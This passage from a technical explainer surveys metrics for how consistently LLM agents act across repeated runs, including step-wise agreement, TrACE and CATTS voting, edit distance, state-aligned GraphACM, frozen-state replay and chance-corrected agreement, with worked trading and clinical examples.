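switch rate = (number of steps whose action differs from the previous one) / (T − 1)

A high switch rate isn't necessarily bad, because the market changes from day to day. The rate can also include switches that don't affect the portfolio, such as the two in the sequence buy, hold, buy.

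Zhang and colleagues write that models keep flipping even when the prompt sets a minimum holding period or lists recent actions. Their appendix doesn't show this, because it measures pairwise agreement, step-wise agreement, the mix of actions, financial results and cumulative returns, none of which compares an action with the previous day's. The experiment is good evidence that runs disagree with each other, but the claim about flipping needs a count of flips.

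The word "flip" can also mean a change between repeats. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, for a June 2026 test of newer models. They recorded situations from a live trading platform and gave each one to a model three times at temperature 0.6. In one version, with 280 comparisons, they removed the option to stay out of the market, so the model had to pick an asset and a direction. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%.

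These rates measure how often three repeats were not unanimous. They imply pairwise agreement of 65% to 77% for Claude Fable 5 and 5% to 40% for the Qwen models. They aren't comparable with the Bitcoin scores, because here the models had many assets to choose from and couldn't hold. They do show that models still differed widely in mid-2026, and that holding can't explain the differences.

### Spending more computation where samples disagree

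An agent can use step-wise agreement while it is working, without completing several runs. At each step, the software samples several candidate actions from the model, carries out one of them and moves on. The candidates are easy to compare because they are all generated for the same situation.

Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, uses this to decide how many candidates to request. The method is called TrACE and works as follows:

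1. Ask the model for two candidate actions at temperature 0.7.
2. Calculate the modal share, after removing differences in capitals, spacing and final punctuation.
3. If it is at least 0.75, carry out the most common action.
4. Otherwise add one candidate at a time until the modal share reaches 0.75 or the total reaches a cap of four or eight, and then carry out the most common action.

With a cap of four calls, each step uses either two or four. If the first two candidates differ, a third can raise the modal share to at most 2/3, so the software always makes a fourth call.

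Sethi compared TrACE with a single call at temperature zero and with voting over a fixed four or eight calls per step. All used a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, running on an ordinary processor. One test had 50 school math problems, each counted as a single step. The other, MiniHouse, had 30 tasks in a simulated house. In each task, the model had to find an object and put it somewhere within 15 steps. Sethi ran each household task three times.

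| Method | Math: correct | Math: calls per problem | House: completed | House: calls per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single call | 78% | 1.00 | 36.7% | 5.87 |
| Vote of four | 82% | 4.00 | 36.7% | 24.67 |
| TrACE, cap of four | 82% | 2.68 | 36.7% | 15.07 |
| Vote of eight | 84% | 8.00 | 36.7% | 46.93 |
| TrACE, cap of eight | 84% | 3.56 | 36.7% | 16.27 |

TrACE did as well as voting with 33% to 65% fewer calls. It averaged 2.68 calls on the 50 math problems, which means that the first two answers matched on 33 problems and differed on 17. Most of the saving therefore came from stopping when the first two answers matched.

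The household results, the only ones from a task with a sequence of decisions, are less impressive. A single call per step did as well as every other method, so TrACE used more than twice as many calls for no benefit. Another table in the paper gives 37.8% for voting and TrACE, which is one more success in 90 attempts. Sethi suggests that the model was too weak to plan these tasks however many times it was called. Even on the math problems, the best method solved only three more problems out of 50 than a single call did.

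Sethi also reports that TrACE with a cap of four makes about as many calls as always voting when the threshold is 1.00, and fewer when it is 0.75. As the method is described, both thresholds should lead to the same number of calls. Two matching candidates have a modal share of 1, so either threshold would accept them, and two different candidates lead to four calls under either. The program may differ from the description.

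Steps with high agreement were more common in household tasks that the model completed. This is limited evidence that high agreement indicates a correct action, because Sethi checked whether the whole task succeeded, not whether the action at that step was right. Easy tasks could produce both high agreement and success.

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues had published a similar idea two months earlier in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), and tested it on websites with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Their method, CATTS, requests a fixed number of candidate actions at every step, usually five. If one has a clear lead, the agent takes it. If the votes are split, the software calls the model again as an "arbiter", which reads the candidates and picks one.

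Margin and Shannon entropy both measure how the votes split. The margin is the vote share of the most common action minus that of the runner-up, so a four-to-one split has a margin of 0.6. Entropy also takes the remaining votes into account. Because differently worded web actions can have the same effect, another model first groups equivalent candidates.

On 165 tasks from the WebArena-Lite benchmark, plain voting succeeded 42.4% of the time and always using the arbiter succeeded 42.8% of the time. CATTS reached 47.9% with 12% fewer tokens than voting. The 47.9% is the result at the best of several thresholds, and Lee and colleagues chose that threshold using the test results. The average over all thresholds was 45.6%. On 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the success rates were 20.2% for voting, 27.4% for the arbiter and 32.0% for CATTS at its best threshold.

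More votes didn't always help. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues think equivalent actions worded differently probably split the vote.

The arbiter could also do harm by overruling a strong majority. Tasks in which it overruled a majority with a margin above 0.7 at least once succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the others. Longer tasks give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority and may also be harder, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the overruling caused the failures. In one example from Lee and colleagues, nine of ten candidates agreed, but the arbiter chose the tenth and the task failed, while following the majority led to success.

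## Matching steps after runs have diverged

Once two runs have taken different actions, the model may face different decisions at the same step number. Suppose a trading agent's prompt lists its holdings, and one morning three of five runs own the stock while two have only cash. The three owners hold and the other two buy. Pairwise agreement is 0.4, although all five runs end the day fully invested and runs with the same holdings make the same choice.

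Steps in trading runs can at least be matched by date. Runs in which agents edit files or move around a simulated house have no dates to match by, and they differ in length.

### One extra action

Suppose a household agent has to wash a cup and put it on the table. In one run it takes six actions:

go to shelf, take cup, go to sink, wash cup, go to table, put down cup

In another run it looks around first and then does exactly the same:

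look, go to shelf, take cup, go to sink, wash cup, go to table, put down cup

A comparison by step number sets "go" against "look", "take" against "go", "go" against "take", and so on. None of the six pairs match, so step-wise agreement is 0, even though the runs differ by only one harmless action.

There are several other ways to compare such runs. Their scores for this pair range from 0 to 0.92:

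| What is compared | Score |
|---|---:|
| Action names at the same step number | 0 |
| Arguments at the same step number | 0 |
| First action only | 0 |
| Actions taken in the same state | 0.77 |
| Sets of action names | 0.80 |
| Sequences of action names, by edit distance | 0.86 |
| Frequencies of action names | 0.92 |

### Edit distance and argument overlap

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The cup runs differ by one insertion and the longer run has seven actions, so their similarity is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86.

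Edit-distance similarity is a poor measure of agreement when each step is tied to a date. Suppose one trading run alternates between buying and selling for six days, starting with a buy, and another alternates starting with a sell. They take opposite sides every day. But deleting the first action of one run and adding an action at the end turns it into the other, so their similarity is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

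Yagubyan compared the tool sequences of office agents using edit distance and found a similarity of 0.87. The 1,140 runs used simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the models.

The lower figure for arguments, 0.69, is the Jaccard similarity averaged over every step number that both runs reached. If the runs called different tools at that step, the score was 0.

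Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably choose the same tools in the same order but vary in details such as search terms, date formats and the wording of messages. Yagubyan acknowledges that part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from misaligned steps. An extra call at the start of a run lowers the tool score slightly but can reduce the argument score to 0, as in the cup example.

Misalignment probably doesn't explain all of the variation in arguments. Llama 3.3 70B had the least similar tool sequences, at 0.71, so its steps should have been misaligned most often. But its argument score was 0.65, higher than GPT-4o's 0.57, even though GPT-4o had a tool score of 0.87. GPT-4o's arguments therefore seem to have varied a lot even when the steps lined up. Aligning the tool names by edit distance and then comparing the arguments of matched calls would show how much they varied.

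Vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, made the agents less consistent. The argument score was 0.52 on these tasks, compared with 0.72 on the others, and the tool score was 0.79, compared with 0.89.

Yagubyan also checked whether each run used the required tools, whether its key arguments matched expected patterns, and whether its final reply covered the request. By this test, 77.1% of runs were correct. Yagubyan then split the combinations of model and task at the median tool score. The more consistent half was correct 90.2% of the time, and the other half 61.2%. The argument score had no clear link with correctness (correlation 0.12).

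The test makes this result more likely. A run that skips a required tool automatically fails, and its sequence also differs from those of successful runs. Differences in arguments often don't affect whether a run passes, because the test accepts any argument that fits the pattern.

### Sets and frequencies of actions

Another way to avoid misalignment is to ignore the order of actions. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* does this by comparing the sets of action types, using Jaccard similarity, and the frequencies of those types. The cup runs share four of their five distinct action names, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.80.

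The frequency score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of each action in the two runs, and m is the average of p and q, then

JSD = ½ Σ_a p_a log₂(p_a / m_a) + ½ Σ_a q_a log₂(q_a / m_a)

This is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no action in common. For the cup runs it is about 0.08, so the score is 0.92.

Comparing action frequencies can miss most of the disagreement that matters. The two hypothetical trading runs took each action the same number of times over 200 days, so their frequency score is 1, even though they made the same trade on only five days. The score also ignores length, so two runs can match even if one takes every action twice as many times as the other.

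*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* compares three extra runs with one reference run, instead of comparing all pairs. This choice can change the score a lot. If three of four runs are identical and the other has nothing in common with them, the average over all six pairs is 0.5. With a reference run, the score is 0 if the reference is the run that differs and 2/3 otherwise.

### The first difference

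Until two runs first differ, they have the same history, so comparing them is fair. Some researchers therefore look only for the first difference.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, looked for the first differing token in repeated runs of coding agents. They collected 60,000 runs, ten for each of 500 tasks in every setting. They found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and they argue that these small differences grow into different strategies. However, a different token doesn't always mean a different action. The completions about Feynman, for example, first differed only in how they worded his birthplace.

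Yagubyan instead looked for the first tool call that differed between runs, and found that 60% of these first differences were in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could therefore check only the first two calls. The 60% figure is weak evidence that early steps are especially unstable, because the runs were short. Easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and hard ones 3.0, so runs had few later steps at which they could differ.

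First differences also tend to come early in longer runs, even if every step is equally unstable. If two runs have a 30% chance of differing at each step, they have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of differing within the first two. Each pair has only one first difference, so a pair that has already diverged can't add to the count at later steps.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, used first differences to look for the source of inconsistent answers. They studied a deployed system that searches product documentation and then writes a reply. They ran 739 questions ten times each, which gives 45 pairs of runs per question, and a language model judged whether the two replies in each pair were equivalent. About a quarter of the pairs (8,092) were not, and for each of these Gupta and colleagues found the earliest point at which the runs acted differently.

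| First difference | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---:|
| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Intermediate reasoning | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

In 20.1% of the pairs, the first difference was the number of searches in the first round. On one question about usage reports, for example, one run started with four searches and another with three.

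Gupta and colleagues conclude that planning searches is the main cause of inconsistency, but the table doesn't establish this because it leaves out the pairs with equivalent answers. If those pairs also began with different numbers of searches about 20% of the time, such a difference wouldn't help predict whether the answers will differ. The shares also depend on the cutoffs for treating two searches or two pieces of reasoning as the same, and Gupta and colleagues didn't try other cutoffs.

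Conditional disagreement makes fuller use of the steps before runs diverge. For each step, it is the share of pairs that choose different actions, among those whose earlier actions were all identical. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) adds up this disagreement over steps 2 to 5 and leaves out any pair of models with fewer than ten such cases.

They used it to compare 100 models, with one run per task, but the same calculation works for repeated runs of one model. They wanted to identify models that behave alike without having to run them. They had each model assign probabilities to the actions in a fixed set of recorded runs, and checked whether models with similar probabilities also acted alike when run. On household tasks, a model's conditional disagreement with the five models whose probabilities were closest to its own was 0.51 standard deviations lower than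 with other models. On a set of web tasks, it was only 0.11 standard deviations lower.

Conditional disagreement soon runs out of data, which is its main weakness. If two runs match at each step with a probability of 70%, only 24% of pairs are still identical when they reach step 5, and 4% when they reach step 10. The remaining pairs probably come mostly from easy tasks, so low disagreement at step 10 may only mean that the pairs from hard tasks have already diverged. If the tools are live, runs with identical actions may also be in different situations, because the same search may return different results.

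Other measures of early behavior were often less reliable than edit distance. When Fujikawa and colleagues split the tasks into random halves, the correlation between halves across four benchmarks was 0.89 to 0.92 for edit distance, 0.70 to 0.91 for disagreement on the first action, and 0.62 to 0.91 for the position of the first difference. They couldn't do this test for conditional disagreement.

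### Comparing actions taken in the same state

The cup runs differ at the start, but after the extra look both agents are soon at the shelf with the same things to do. State-aligned comparison uses these later steps too, because it compares actions that runs took in the same situation, or state, regardless of the step number.

GraphACM, the method of Ma and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Run the agent several times on the same task.
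2. Describe the state before each action, using the current situation and what the agent has already done or learned.
3. Merge identical states from different runs into one node of a graph, and draw each action as an arrow from one node to the next.
4. At each node, calculate the pairwise agreement S_v between the runs that visited it. If a run visited more than once, use only its last action there.
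5. Set S_v to 0 if only one run visited the node.
6. Multiply each node's agreement by n_v, the number of runs that visited it. Add up the results and divide by the total number of actions in all runs:

score = Σ_v n_v S_v / (total number of actions)

In the cup example, both runs visit the starting state and disagree there, so it scores 0. Only the second run visits the state after looking, so that state also scores 0. The runs then share five more states and agree at each. There are 13 actions in total, so the score is (5 × 2 × 1) / 13 = 0.77.

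Ma and colleagues give a real example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3.8-27B had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet and succeeded in all ten runs. The runs contained 60 actions but only 11 different states. At the start, the model looked around in five runs and went straight to countertop 1 in the other five. Each group of five runs has 10 matching pairs, so 20 of the 45 pairs match and the agreement is 0.44.

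Agreement was 0.60 after the looking step, meaning four of the five runs took the same next action. It was 0.80 at countertop 1, which fits a nine-to-one split between ten runs. All ten runs then converged again at countertop 2 and took identical actions from there on.

Ma and colleagues don't give the overall score for this task, but it can be estimated. An agent at countertop 2 has to take the saltshaker, go to the cabinet and put the saltshaker down, which accounts for 30 actions.

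| State | Runs | Agreement | Runs × agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 10 | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| After looking | 5 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Countertop 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Three states from countertop 2 on | 10 each | 1.00 | 30.0 |

The total is 45.4. If the other five actions contributed nothing, the score is 45.4/60, or about 0.76. Comparing the runs by step number would have shown far less agreement, because in 25 of the 45 pairs one run looked first and the other didn't, so most of their steps would have been misaligned.

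### How well the alignment methods predict success

Ma and colleagues tested GraphACM on three benchmarks with three models, running each task ten times at temperature 1. They counted a task as a success if at least half of its runs succeeded, and used AUROC to measure how well each consistency score separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

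GraphACM averaged 0.811, and the next-best consistency measure, Yagubyan's argument score, averaged 0.729. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.769. The table shows averages over the three models. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps through code, and in WebShop they shop online.

| Measure | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GraphACM | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
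| Arguments at the same step number | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Action sets | 0.727 | 0.812 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| Edit distance over tool names | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.548 | 0.674 |
| Action frequencies | 0.598 | 0.758 | 0.605 | 0.654 |

Most of GraphACM's advantage comes from ALFWorld. On AppWorld, it is barely ahead of edit distance. On WebShop, action sets do no better than guessing, presumably because every run uses the same few kinds of action, such as searching and clicking.

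Arguments predicted success better than tool names, which is surprising because Yagubyan found the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference. In ALFWorld, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of steps, so the action name gives little information without the destination. When Ma and colleagues ignored arguments, GraphACM's average fell from 0.811 to 0.794. On AppWorld, where the models used between 173 and 227 different functions, ignoring arguments slightly improved the predictions.

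### What counts as the same state

GraphACM's results depend heavily on the definition of a state. A definition that is too broad merges situations that call for different actions, so sensible differences look like inconsistency. If the definition is too narrow, runs rarely share a state and most nodes score 0.

Ma and colleagues used a different definition for each benchmark:

- **ALFWorld:** the latest observation, the agent's location, what it is holding, the available commands, and the objects it has moved.
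- **AppWorld:** the successful calls that changed something, and the information that the agent has looked up.
- **WebShop:** the current page, product and options, and the pages that the agent has already opened.

The ALFWorld definition doesn't record everything the agent has seen, so a run that looked around can return to the same state as one that didn't. The AppWorld definition does, so if one run makes an extra lookup at the start, all its later states differ from those of the other run, unless the other run later looks up the same thing. Under the AppWorld definition, the cup runs would share only their starting state, where they disagree, and their score would fall from 0.77 to 0. This may partly explain why GraphACM's advantage is so small on AppWorld.

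Neither definition is wrong. A language model's next action can depend on everything in its prompt, including an old lookup, so two agents in the same room may not be in the same situation. But a definition that includes the whole history allows no comparison after two runs first differ, which is also the weakness of conditional disagreement. Ma and colleagues say that the quality of the definition matters, but they didn't test how the results change with other definitions.

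The rule that gives 0 to states visited by only one run also has a large effect on the score. It counts these states as complete disagreement, although another run might have chosen the same action there. Leaving out the five unmatched actions in the saltshaker example would raise the score from about 0.76 to 0.83.

Without the rule, ten runs that agreed on the first two steps and then all diverged from one another would get a perfect score, because only the first two states would be compared.

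However, the rule makes the score depend on the number of runs. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of visiting a certain state. If one run visits it, the chance that at least one other run does too is 20% with two runs in total and 87% with ten. On average, adding runs doesn't change the agreement at a shared state, but it tends to raise the overall score, so two agents should be compared using the same number of runs.

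The score also penalizes agents for returning to earlier states, because each run counts only once at a node but all its actions count in the total. If ten identical runs each have ten actions, two of them in states the run had already visited, the score is 80/100 despite perfect agreement.

This may help GraphACM to predict success, since agents that are stuck tend to wander. On ALFWorld, failed tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average and successful ones 15 to 23. GraphACM may therefore be detecting long, aimless runs as well as disagreement, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare it with run length alone. In the customer-service tasks of *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, the number of turns alone had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.83, with values above 0.5 for 14 of 15 combinations of model and task type.

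### Replaying a frozen state

In frozen-state replay, a researcher records a state and gives it to the model repeatedly instead of waiting for two runs to reach the same state. Barton and colleagues did this with situations from a live trading platform. The method makes the comparison fair at every recorded step, including late ones, and each repeat needs only one call to the model.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tried this on 50 airline customer-service tasks with gpt-4o-mini. At every step of a recorded conversation, the model chose its next action five more times at temperature 0.7. The software only compared these actions with the recorded one and didn't carry them out.

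Agreement on the next action predicted success only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of at most 0.588. The paper suggests that complete runs contain more information because they show whether the agent recovers from a different choice. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only 12 of the 50 recorded runs succeeded, and the best score from complete runs was 0.647, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.81.

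A replay can also continue to the end of the task. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) did this with coding agents at temperature zero. The software stopped a recorded run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the files by repeating the recorded commands, restored the conversation, and let the model continue. When the same model continued from the 30% point, its next action differed from the recorded one in 5.6% of cases for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 35.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. By the end of the task, 53% of the larger model's continuations and 96% of the smaller model's had departed from the recorded run. The models also used different compressed number formats, so size may not be the reason for the gap.

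Such a test is fair only if the restored state matches the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) distinguishes the state of the environment, the state of the running software (such as its random-number streams), and the history visible to the agent. The paper criticizes earlier replay studies for not measuring how closely their restored runs reproduce the originals. Gonuguntla did partly check this, finding that 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands gave the same return code, which shows whether a command succeeded. Commands with matching return codes can still produce different output.

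Some evaluations skip the rebuilding and reuse the rest of the recorded run, which assumes that a different action would have changed nothing afterward. Gonuguntla measured how much of the recording was still valid, counting only the actions before the first difference as valid. When the same model continued from the 30% point, 74% of the remaining recorded actions were valid for the larger model and 27% for the smaller one. When the other model took over, the figures were 8% and 3%. These figures may be too low, because runs can return to the same state after a difference, as all ten did in the saltshaker task.

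## How a dominant action such as hold raises agreement

The two runs of the hypothetical trading agent matched on 172 of 200 days (86%), and on 167 of those 172 days both runs held. Each run held on 90% of days, so the two were bound to match often, whatever the agent based its decisions on. Chance agreement is how often the runs would match if each kept its usual mix of actions but spread them over the days at random.

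### Deriving chance agreement

One way to calculate chance agreement is to compare every day of the first run with every day of the second, including different dates such as March 3 and November 12. With 200 days in each run, that makes 200 × 200 = 40,000 comparisons. Both actions are holds in 180 × 180 = 32,400 of them, both are buys in 10 × 10 = 100, and both are sells in another 100. The share that matches is 32,600/40,000, or 81.5%.

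The usual formula does the same with shares instead of counts. If p_a and q_a are the shares of action a in the two runs, then

chance agreement = Σ_a p_a q_a

Both runs have the same shares here, so this is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815. The expected pairwise agreement for a single decision is also a sum of squares, but in that formula p_a is the probability of an action on one particular day, rather than its share over the whole year.

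The observed 86% is only 4.5 points above chance, or nine extra matching days out of 200. By chance, both runs would hold on 162 days and make the same trade on one. They actually both held on 167 days and made the same trade on five. The trades matched more often than chance would predict, but they are so rare that this adds only four days to the total.

"Chance" can be defined in other ways. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain three common definitions by imagining that raters with two labels toss coins. The coins can be fair, weighted by each rater's own label frequencies, or weighted by the raters' average frequencies. With three actions, the fair version gives 33%, which makes 86% look impressive only because it ignores how often the agent holds. The other two both give 81.5% here, and they rarely differ much for repeated runs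 of one model. If one run held on 95% of days and the other on 85%, with their trades split evenly between buys and sells, individual frequencies would give 81.1% and average frequencies 81.5%.

### How the share of holds affects the score

The table shows chance agreement for four shares of holds, assuming buys and sells are equally common. The second column gives the lowest possible agreement between two runs with that share of holds.

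| Share of holds | Two runs match: lowest possible | Two runs match: by chance | Three runs unanimous: by chance | Five runs unanimous: by chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 40% | 53.5% | 35.0% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 80% | 81.5% | 72.9% | 59.0% |
| 98% | 96% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 90.4% |

If two runs each hold on 98% of days, they can disagree on at most 4% of days, because each trades on only 2%. Unanimity is a stricter test than pairwise agreement, but frequent holds raise it too. If five runs each hold on 98% of days and choose their trading days at random, they are still unanimous on nine days out of ten.

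In the trading system from *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 read market data and news for each trading date and recommended one of five stances, from aggressive buying to aggressive selling. It recommended "scale in" on 113 of the 117 dates with a usable reply, and on 115 of 118 in a second set of replies. The two sets matched on 109 of the 116 dates they shared. This 94% agreement was the lowest possible given how often each set recommended "scale in".

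The two sets differed on seven of those 116 dates and together contained only seven recommendations other than "scale in", so no rare recommendation can have appeared in both sets on the same date. Chance agreement was also about 94%. With so few rare recommendations, chance would produce an overlap on only about 0.1 dates, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that the model picks them at random. The second set also used a corrected calendar of economic releases, which may explain some of the changes. But the 94% agreement is no evidence that the model repeats its rare recommendations.

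A dominant category can also raise agreement between different models. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) classified 7,763 failures in commercial recommendations by stage, for OpenAI and for Anthropic. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but about 96% of each provider's failures were at the first stage, so chance agreement was 93.0%. The paper argues that this imbalance doesn't fully explain the match, because agreement varied with how prominent the recommended item was. This argument is weak because agreement rose where first-stage failures were more common, and chance agreement would rise there too.

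Raw agreement can also distort a ranking of models, because some trade much more than others. In one task of *LiveOption* (2026), a test of options trading, the number of completed trades ranged from 164 to 852 across models. The next table compares the agreement of Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin agents with chance, again assuming equal numbers of buys and sells. Its pairwise figures are implied by the published scores at temperature zero.

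| Model | Share of holds | Chance agreement | Implied pairwise agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5.2 | over 80% | at least 66% | 78–80% |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | about 80% | 66% | 71–80% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 75–80% | 59–66% | 70–73% |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | about 75% | 59% | 60–65% |
| grok-4.1-fast | 55–60% | 40–44% | 56–59% |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | over 50% | at least 38% | 33–42% |

The models that held most also had the highest raw agreement. Claude-sonnet-4.5 had higher raw agreement than grok-4.1-fast, but its agreement was only 1 to 6 points above chance, compared with 12 to 19 for grok-4.1-fast. The gap would be smaller if grok-4.1-fast's trades were mostly buys or mostly sells, since that would raise its chance agreement. Gemini-3-pro-preview's agreement may not have been above chance.

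### Two agents with the same share of holds

Suppose two agents each run for 200 days, holding on 90% of days, buying on 5% and selling on 5%. The first ignores the market and picks its action at random each day, at those rates. The second makes the same 20 trades on the same days in every run and holds on the other 180.

| | Random agent | Repeating agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of holds | 90% | 90% |
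| Chance agreement | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Expected pairwise agreement | 81.5% | 100% |
| Days on which two runs make the same trade | 1 | 20 |

A researcher can't distinguish these agents by their share of holds or by chance agreement, because both depend only on how often each action occurs. The researcher has to compare the runs day by day.

The gap between observed and chance agreement measures how much the agent's action probabilities change from day to day. Let p_a(t) be the probability of action a on day t, and p̄_a its average over all days. If the runs are independent and have the same probabilities, expected pairwise agreement averaged over the days is

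mean over t of Σ_a p_a(t)² = Σ_a p̄_a² + Σ_a Var_t(p_a(t))

The first term on the right is chance agreement. The second adds up how much each action's probability varies across days. The random agent has the same probabilities every day, so its second term is zero. For the repeating agent, every probability is either 0 or 1, and the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.185, which brings the total to 100%. For the agent with 86% agreement, the second term is an estimated 4.5 points out of a possible 18.5.

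Even the repeating agent may not be responding to the market. If it traded every tenth day regardless of prices, its runs would still match perfectly.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on live markets, uses a different check for random trading. It delays an agent's actions by several days and measures the effect on performance. If the actions were unrelated to the market, a delay should make no systematic difference. Delays reduced performance, so *LiveTradeBench* concludes that the agents weren't trading at random. This check needs only one run, but it doesn't show whether a second run would produce the same trades.

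An agent that always holds scores 100% on pairwise agreement, modal share and unanimity, with any number of runs. Chance agreement is also 100%, so kappa coefficients, which measure agreement above chance, are undefined. A program that prints "hold" without reading its input would get the same scores. *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) treats this as a lack of information, because labels that hardly vary provide little evidence of how reliable the labeling process is. More runs on the same quiet days won't help, so the researcher needs days on which the agent might do something else.

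### Autocratic and avoidant chairs

Changing the prompt can raise agreement just by making one decision dominant. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this with a simulated spine surgery department. Seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord.

In each case, a resident presented the patient's history and a radiologist reported the imaging. A neurologist, an anesthesiologist and a rehabilitation physician then assessed the risks. The deputy chair raised options and objections, the rehabilitation physician answered, and the chair decided. The main options were to operate now, order more tests first, or treat without surgery.

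Bai and colleagues generated the reports on each case once and replayed them word for word in every run. They changed only the prompts of the chair and the deputy. One version told the chair to run the meeting as it saw fit. The other three gave it a persona:

- The **consultative** chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions and respond to reasonable objections.
- The **autocratic** chair had to decide quickly and reject objections.
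- The **avoidant** chair had to magnify risks and look for more evidence.

For the three personas, the deputy's prompt included a description of the chair and instructions on how to behave toward it. Each version ran three times per case, for 240 runs in total.

| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| More tests first | 42% | 48% | 7% | 95% |
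| Treat without surgery | 2% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| All three runs agree | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The autocratic and avoidant chairs look far more consistent than the chair without a persona. To find out how much of this came from the chairs' preference for one decision, Bai and colleagues summed the cubes of the decision shares, which gives the chance that three random decisions match. For the autocratic chair, this is 0.933³ + 0.067³, or 81%.

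The autocratic chair was unanimous on 17 of 20 cases, when chance would produce about 16.3. The avoidant chair was unanimous on 18, compared with 17.1 by chance. Without a persona, the chair was unanimous on only 10, but chance would produce just 5.

The excess over chance was about 4 points for the autocratic and avoidant chairs and 25 points for the chair without a persona. This comparison is a little unfair to the autocratic chair, which could exceed chance by at most 19 points, compared with 75 for the chair without a persona. But the autocratic chair also achieved a smaller share of its possible excess (a fifth) than the chair without a persona (a third). Fleiss' kappa makes a similar adjustment using pairs of runs, and it didn't rise for any persona.

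With only 20 cases, the kappas are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa between the autocratic chair and the chair without a persona runs from −0.54 to 0.34, so a substantial rise or fall is possible. Bai and colleagues added this analysis after setting their plan and label it exploratory. The dominant decision can explain most of the rise in raw agreement, but the personas may still have changed consistency beyond chance.

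Bai and colleagues interpret the result as trading noise for bias, as Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define the terms in *Noise*. Noise is scatter among judgments that should be the same, and bias is a systematic shift in one direction. A chair with a fixed policy produces less scatter, but any bias in the policy affects every patient.

The strongest support for this reading is that the two most consistent chairs made opposite decisions. Given the same evidence, the autocratic chair operated at once in 93% of runs and the avoidant chair in 2%, so at most one of them could have had the right policy for these patients.

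In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, incontinence and mild cognitive decline. His scans showed compression of the spinal cord, but also signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can cause the same symptoms. Without a persona, the chair chose surgery in one run, treatment without surgery in another, and more tests in a third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus, while the consultative chair ordered more tests every time.

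The man's real doctors also performed the neck operation first. His walking kept getting worse over the next year, and after a further test they placed a shunt to drain the fluid. This doesn't prove that operating first was a mistake, and Bai and colleagues don't assume the published treatment was correct. They define "bias" as a shift away from the decisions the chair made without a persona, and those decisions may have been biased too.

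The autocratic chair's three runs disagreed on only three cases, the same three in which the chair without a persona never operated, so the autocratic chair wasn't simply applying a constant rule. The personas seem to have changed how much evidence the chair required before operating, but mostly not which cases it judged most suitable for surgery.

With weaker personas, one action dominated less and the runs agreed less often. Bai and colleagues also wrote versions that described only the chair's character, with no rules of conduct, and ran each twice per case. The autocratic version operated at once in 77.5% of runs, and its two runs differed on 25% of cases, compared with about 35% expected by chance. The avoidant version ordered more tests first in 82.5% of runs, and its two runs differed on 35% of cases, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

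The shift in decisions also appeared when Bai and colleagues used a different model for the chair and deputy, and when they reworded the rules. Those checks had only one run per case, so they can't confirm the finding about agreement.

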